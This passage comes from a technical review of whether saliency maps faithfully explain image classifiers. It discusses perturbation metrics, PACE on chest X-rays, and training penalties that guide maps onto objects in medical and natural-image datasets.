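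Earlier work had found similar problems. *That's the Wrong Lung!* (2022) reports that replacing "left" with "right" in the text did not substantially change what a radiology model highlighted. *Seeing the Trees for the Forest* offers a possible mechanism, which is that vision-language models give some background patches unusually large internal values that draw attention away from diseased areas. The problem may be worse in medicine, since Liu and colleagues note in *How Do Medical MLLMs Fail?* that earlier research found such models could use the right regions in natural scenes.

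### Weaknesses of perturbation tests

If occlusion and similar tests are unreliable, PACE's low correlation may not show that it is unfaithful. In *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022) criticised deletion and insertion for using only the order of a map's values. They rescaled one Score-CAM map so that a broad bright area shrank to a small spot. A viewer would read the two versions differently, but both get the same deletion and insertion scores.

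They proposed adding a measure that uses the values. If $s_k$ is the map's value for the area removed at step $k$, and $c_k$ is the class score before that removal, the fall in the score is

$$v_k = c_k - c_{k+1}$$

*Deletion correlation* is the linear correlation between $s_k$ and $v_k$. It is high when deleting areas with large saliency values causes large falls in the class score. *Insertion correlation* is computed the same way, but while restoring the image. The table gives the results for a ResNet-50 on bird photographs.

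| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion correlation | Insertion correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.0161 | 0.21 | 0.35 | −0.07 |
| Score-CAM | 0.0207 | 0.27 | 0.32 | −0.05 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.0215 | 0.26 | 0.36 | −0.04 |
| RISE | 0.0279 | 0.18 | 0.57 | −0.11 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.0286 | 0.16 | 0.35 | −0.12 |

A different method scores best in each column, although all four measures are supposed to test whether a map shows what the classifier used. The insertion correlations are so close to zero that Gomez and colleagues compare them to those of random values.

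Their other criticism is that the tests use images unlike any the classifier was trained on. They projected the network's internal representations of 100 partly masked photographs and 500 unaltered ones onto a plane. With 40% of the image masked, the representations already lay far from the normal ones, while those of blurred images stayed closer. Such projections distort distances, so this illustrates the problem more than it measures it. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that their own correlation measures rely on the same unnatural images.

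Later papers reduced these problems but did not remove them. *Poly-CAM* (2022) uses blurred images and subtracts the deletion score from the insertion score, but still calls visual assessment the "golden standard" for comparing maps. That would bring back the human judgement of plausibility that Jacovi and Goldberg wanted to exclude from faithfulness tests. *Making Sense of Dependence* prefers deletion to insertion, but its scores on both tests depend on how fine a grid it uses to make the map.

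Qiu also ran the deletion test, and the ranking of methods varied by network. PACE came last on DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50, but on ConvNeXt-Tiny it beat Grad-CAM and was statistically indistinguishable from CAM.

### How much of the disagreement survives

The objection about unnatural images is weaker for Qiu's main occlusion test than for deletion, because covering one cell, about 0.4% of the image, leaves each X-ray close to the original. The greater risk is that the change is too small. *Abnormality Detection and Localization in Chest X-Rays using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) found that black squares worked better than grey ones, because X-rays are already mostly grey and a grey square hides little. Qiu's squares were grey and only 14 pixels wide. If a classifier can recognise an effusion from any of several cells, covering one of them may also have little effect.

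These faults would help explain why all the correlations are low. They don't readily explain why PACE's is the lowest, since Qiu compared all three maps with the same occlusion results. Random error in those results should weaken each correlation by about the same factor and leave their order unchanged, though a systematic error could still favour one map. The rank correlation also gives all 256 cells equal weight, so PACE might order the few important cells correctly but score low because it misorders the many that hardly matter. The deletion results for ConvNeXt-Tiny don't rule this out.

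There is another reason to think PACE is less faithful, and it does not depend on occlusion. A CAM's values add up to the class score, apart from any constant, and PACE breaks that relationship by multiplying them by a separate network's anomaly scores. Its lower correlation is therefore unsurprising.

The evidence that PACE localises better is more fragile, because it depends on the box rule and on settings that Qiu chose with the test boxes. CheXlocalize is a cleaner check because Qiu applied PACE there once, with all its settings unchanged. At IoU 0.1, PACE's accuracy was 0.056 below CAM's, so the reversal between those two maps did not carry over. But PACE still beat Grad-CAM by 0.042, even though Grad-CAM had larger boxes, which usually help at such a low threshold. PACE also had a lower correlation with occlusion than Grad-CAM, 0.139 against 0.197. One such case refutes the idea that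 the map with better overlap must be more faithful, though it doesn't show how often the two measures rank maps differently.

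## Training classifiers to place their maps on the object

Qiu's PACE changed the heatmap without changing the classifier. Other researchers train the classifier so that its maps fall on the object. If the localisation score then rises, the classifier may have stopped using the context, or it may still use the same evidence but produce a map that fits the object better.

### Human masks and moving images

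Most of these methods add a penalty for a badly behaved map to the usual classification loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{map}}$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets how much the map matters. One kind of penalty needs human-drawn masks. In "right for the right reasons", a method that Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez introduced in 2017, the mask $m$ is 1 outside the object and 0 on it. The penalty is the squared size of the gradient that remains outside the object:

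$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{map}} = \lVert m \odot \nabla_x f(x) \rVert_2^2$$

*Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (Rao, Böhle and colleagues, 2023) went further and used a localisation measure as the training target. Its penalty is the negative of the energy proportion, so training pushes the map's value into the human-drawn box.

The other kind of penalty needs no masks. Pillai, Abbasi Koohpayegani and colleagues (2021), in *Consistent Explanations by Contrastive Learning*, start from the idea that if someone flips or crops a photograph, its map should flip or crop in the same way. If $g(x)$ is the Grad-CAM map of image $x$ and $T_i$ is the random change applied to image $i$, their penalty is

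$$L_i = -\log \frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(T_i(g(x_i)),\, g(T_i(x_i)))/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(T_i(g(x_i)),\, g(T_j(x_j)))/\tau\big)}$$

The numerator compares the changed map with the map of the changed image. The denominator adds comparisons with the maps of other images, and $\tau$ controls how much differences in similarity matter. Without these other images, a network could satisfy the penalty by producing the same uniform map for every image. When Pillai and colleagues removed the comparisons with other images, the share of ResNet-50's map value inside the ImageNet boxes fell to 39.8%, below the 54.8% reached with ordinary training.

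This formula does not refer to the object, so a network that recognises ducks by water could satisfy it with a map that follows the water. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) warns that training without annotations may settle on regions with no clear meaning, while human masks are costly to collect.

### How a map can improve without a change of evidence

A gradient measures only the effect of tiny changes, so penalising it may not reduce the effect of a large change. Suppose $w$ is the amount of water in a picture, from 0 to 1, and water adds $3w^2 - 2w^3$ to the score for "duck". The gradient is $6w(1-w)$, which is zero at both $w = 0$ and $w = 1$. If every training picture has either no water or the maximum amount, the penalty is zero and the gradient map leaves the water blank, but removing all the water from a picture with $w = 1$ still lowers the score by 1.

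Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, address this weakness by penalising the largest gradient within a set distance of the training image. In the example, searching halfway from $w=1$ to $w=0$ would find a gradient of 1.5. If no gradient within distance $\epsilon$ exceeds $\delta$, changing the masked pixels by up to $\epsilon$ can change the output by at most $\delta\epsilon$. Finding the true maximum is impractical for large networks, so the method approximates it.

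Consistency training can move the map's value into the cells over the object, but those cells have wide receptive fields, so they can still carry information about the surroundings.

Pillai and colleagues' results are compatible with this. Consistency training raised the share of Grad-CAM's value inside the ImageNet boxes from 54.8% to 71.8%, while classification accuracy fell from 76.1% to 74.6%. The insertion score improved from 0.486 to 0.522. But when they explained the same networks with the contrastive method of Zhang, Lin and colleagues, the share rose only from 74.8% to 75.5%. If the training had made the network rely more on the object, the second method should probably have shown a larger increase, although its maps started higher and had less room to improve.

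Pillai and colleagues' pictures are also ambiguous. For "volleyball", the ordinary network's map marked the players and the retrained network's map marked the ball. They count this as a success, but they did not remove the players to see whether the retrained network still relied on them. For "dogsled", the retrained network's map moved from the sled to the dog, which they list as a failure. They assume that Grad-CAM is faithful.

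### Consistency training on brain scans

Akter and colleagues applied this training to the Cheng collection of brain MRI slices, in which the classifier must tell meningioma, glioma and pituitary tumours apart. They trained ResNet-50 with and without the consistency penalty, and used radiologists' tumour outlines only for evaluation.

They divided the patients into five groups of 45 to 48 and tested on each group in turn. They kept all of a patient's slices in the same group, so no network was tested on a patient it had trained on. The table gives the average and standard deviation over the five groups. Region removal splits the image into 70 patches of similar pixels and deletes them in the order given by the map. A higher score is better.

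| | Ordinary training | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy (%) | 93.63 ± 1.91 | 94.87 ± 1.56 |
| Pointing game (%) | 27.24 ± 3.76 | 36.02 ± 4.00 |
| Map value inside the tumour (%) | 11.17 ± 1.60 | 18.01 ± 2.70 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 ± 0.06 | 0.78 ± 0.07 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 ± 0.07 | 0.41 ± 0.07 |
| Region removal (higher is better) | 0.57 ± 0.04 | 0.57 ± 0.07 |

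Both localisation scores rose by about twice the spread between groups, and for all three tumour types. The changes in insertion and deletion were smaller than the spread and were in opposite directions. Akter and colleagues conclude that better localisation did not consistently improve faithfulness, and the data support no stronger claim. They don't claim that faithfulness got worse.

The experiment used a single random seed, so it can't show how much the scores would vary if the same network were trained again on the same patients. Akter and colleagues also did not measure whether the maps moved with the images, which is the property the penalty rewards. Some random crops kept as little as 8% of a scan and may have cut out the tumour altogether.

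Both networks classified more than 94% of pituitary tumours correctly, but the map's peak lay on the tumour in only 7.1% of cases with ordinary training and 12.7% with consistency training. The tumour contained 3.2% and 5.1% of the map's value, respectively. Other work has predicted the tumour type in this collection from tissue outside the tumour, so these maps may correctly show that the networks use that tissue as a shortcut, or they may misrepresent what the networks use.

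The perturbation scores don't settle the question. With ordinary training, the pituitary maps had the best deletion score (0.07) and region-removal score (0.91) of the three types, but the worst insertion score (0.43). The meningioma maps had an excellent insertion score (0.96) but a poor deletion score (0.69). One possible cause is that the network labels nearly empty scans "meningioma". That would keep the probability of meningioma high and the probability of a pituitary tumour low on heavily edited scans, however the map ranked the pixels.

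### Why two networks' perturbation scores are hard to compare

A perturbation score depends on the network as well as the map. Suppose two classifiers each give a three-cell image a probability of 0.9. In classifier A, all of it comes from one cell, while in classifier B each of the three cells contributes 0.3. Both have perfectly faithful maps, and the table shows how the probability changes as cells are removed in the order each map ranks them.

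| | None removed | One | Two | Three | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Classifier B | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.45 |

Classifier B's score looks three times as bad, although its map contains no error. The score would be 0.45 for any order of removal, so it cannot be used to judge the map here. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) uses toy models to make the same point about a closely related score. It proposes rescaling each result between the best and worst scores possible for that model, which takes a lot of computation.

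In the brain-scan experiment, the insertion and deletion scores both rose by 0.05. A network that stays more confident when part of the scan is missing will score higher on both, even if its maps are equally faithful. The insertion score minus the deletion score, a combination that *Poly-CAM* uses, was 0.37 for both networks.

A cleaner test would hold the network fixed. Researchers could delete pixels from the retrained network's input in the order given by its own map, then in the order given by the original network's map, and then at random. If its own map did no better than the original network's, the retraining would have made the map look better without making it a more faithful explanation.

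### Masks and shifted X-rays

Researchers can also test whether training changed what a network relies on by breaking the link between the context and the label in the test images and checking whether the network stays accurate. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) did this with chest X-rays in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. Their results contradicted their initial assumption that a network with well-placed maps would also generalise well.

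In one dataset, the task was to detect an enlarged heart in X-rays from two collections. 90% of the sick patients came from one collection in training and 90% from the other in testing, so a network that had learned to recognise the collection would fail. The mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the image, where the collections differ visibly. In the other dataset, the task was to detect pneumonia. The misleading cue was the direction in which the X-rays had passed through the patient, and the masks were boxes drawn by radiologists.

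Viviano and colleagues compared ordinary training with five ways of using the masks, which were available only during training:

- *Masked* trains on images whose pixels outside the mask are shuffled.
- *ActDiff* penalises differences between the network's internal response to the full image and to the shuffled one.
- *Adversarial* trains the network until a second network can't tell those two responses apart.
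- *GradMask* and *RRR* (right for the right reasons) penalise gradients outside the mask.

The table gives averages over ten random seeds. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level. IoU compares the mask with an equally large area containing the highest values of the plain gradient map.

| Training | Heart: AUROC | Heart: IoU | Pneumonia: AUROC | Pneumonia: IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
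| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

The networks with the best maps were not the ones that generalised best. For hearts, Masked had the highest AUROC but slightly worse maps than ordinary training. For pneumonia, GradMask had the best maps but detected the disease no better than chance. ActDiff generalised best on that task, though its maps were slightly worse than the ordinary network's. Without a shift in the test data, GradMask raised IoU on the heart task from 0.48 to 0.55 but AUROC only from 0.93 to 0.94.

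Some results suggest a connection. ActDiff and GradMask improved both measures on the heart task. They also raised the IoU of occlusion maps from 0.41 to 0.62 and 0.50 respectively, so covering areas inside the circle affected these networks more than before. On a synthetic task with a misleading square in one corner, AUROC and IoU rose together across all the trained networks. Even there, the maps of Masked networks still marked the square, although the networks did not use it to classify images.

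A mask can exclude a corner square because the square occupies one place. The direction of an X-ray changes the appearance of the whole chest, including the lungs, so a network can use only pixels inside the mask and still rely on the misleading cue. Viviano and colleagues suggest that the cause of poor generalisation may not always be confined to one part of the image. They also caution that their datasets were small and the shifts large.

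### The claim that boxes improve trust

KC and Zhang (2021) reach a more optimistic conclusion in *Improving the trustworthiness of image classification models by utilizing bounding-box annotations*. They trained ResNet-50 on CUB's bird photographs with separate penalties on the gradients inside and outside the bird's bounding box. Localisation accuracy rose from 0.236 to 0.343, and Dabkowski and Gal's crop score, where lower is better, fell from 0.466 to 0.283. The networks also classified images more accurately and withstood adversarial changes better.

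Much of the gain occurred without using the boxes. A version that ignored them and penalised all gradients equally reached a localisation accuracy of 0.30 and a crop score of 0.343. The remaining difference in localisation accuracy, about 0.04, is small compared with that version's standard deviation of 0.169 over three runs. The localisation accuracy measure also requires a correct label, so part of any gain may come from better classification.

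None of these measures shows that the networks relied less on the background. KC and Zhang did not test the networks on images with the background removed or replaced. Resistance to adversarial changes is a poor substitute for such a test, because the adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest relative sensitivity to the object among the networks that Moayeri and colleagues tested with noise.

### When guidance does reduce reliance on context

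Rao and colleagues provide better evidence that guiding a map can change a classifier. They used Waterbirds-100, a set of composite images in which every training image shows a land bird on land or a waterbird on water. In the test images, each kind of bird is equally likely to appear on either background. The team had bounding boxes for only 1% of the training images.

Without guidance, the networks correctly classified 43.4% of waterbirds on land. Training with the energy penalty raised this to 56.1%, and a penalty that pushes the map to fill the whole box raised it to 51.1%. The standard deviations over four runs were between 1.9 and 4.0 points. The networks therefore relied less on the background, although with two classes 56.1% is only a little better than guessing. When the networks had to classify the background instead, and the penalty pushed the map outside the box, accuracy on the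 hardest group also rose, from 56.6% to 62.8%.

The use of B-cos networks may have helped, because they are designed so that the map shows exactly how much each pixel contributes to the score. Penalising such a map penalises the contributions themselves. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that this kind of success is evidence for the attribution method, because its signal steered a model away from a known confounder, but that it doesn't replace a test of faithfulness.

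Rao and colleagues found that better localisation generally came with some loss of accuracy on ordinary photographs, where the test images also contain the usual context. This is expected if guidance stops the classifier from using context that still helps it predict the class.

Work from 2025 and 2026 adds qualified support. Ghitu and colleagues report that their stronger gradient penalty cut test errors by 20% compared with earlier methods, and that masks on a fifth of the training examples were enough. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, compared penalties on the map with changes to the training images. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured patch in the corner, a background that matched the class, or a tint over the whole image. The shortcut agreed with the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of training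 images. They tested the networks on images with random shortcuts, on the clothing alone and on the shortcut alone.

Penalties on the map raised the share of its value that fell on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy with random shortcuts by at most 1.6 points. Adding training images that showed only the clothing improved the maps less, but raised this accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average and shifted the networks from the shortcut to the clothing the most. Dembinsky and colleagues chose each penalty's strength by accuracy with random shortcuts, so these accuracy gains may be overstated. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) also alters the training images, to stop classifiers from relying on backgrounds that happen to accompany a class.

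The maps improved most for gradient-based methods, the family used in the training penalty. They improved less, and less consistently, for occlusion and other methods that test the network on altered images. This again suggests that some of the improvement was in the maps rather than the classifier. Clothing-only training helped most against the patch and the strongly matched backgrounds, which a mask can remove, and less against the tint, which also covers the clothing.

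Dembinsky and colleagues also ran a perturbation test, which compares removing the highest-ranked pixels first with removing the lowest-ranked first. In one setting with the corner patch, combining all their training objectives improved the classifier's accuracy with random shortcuts, made it rely more on the clothing and improved the placement of the maps, but the perturbation scores fell. They think the maps shifted towards the clothing more than the classifier's reliance did. Alternatively, the scores may have fallen because the evidence went from a small patch, which a map can isolate in its first few pixels, to a whole garment, for which even a perfect map would score lower.
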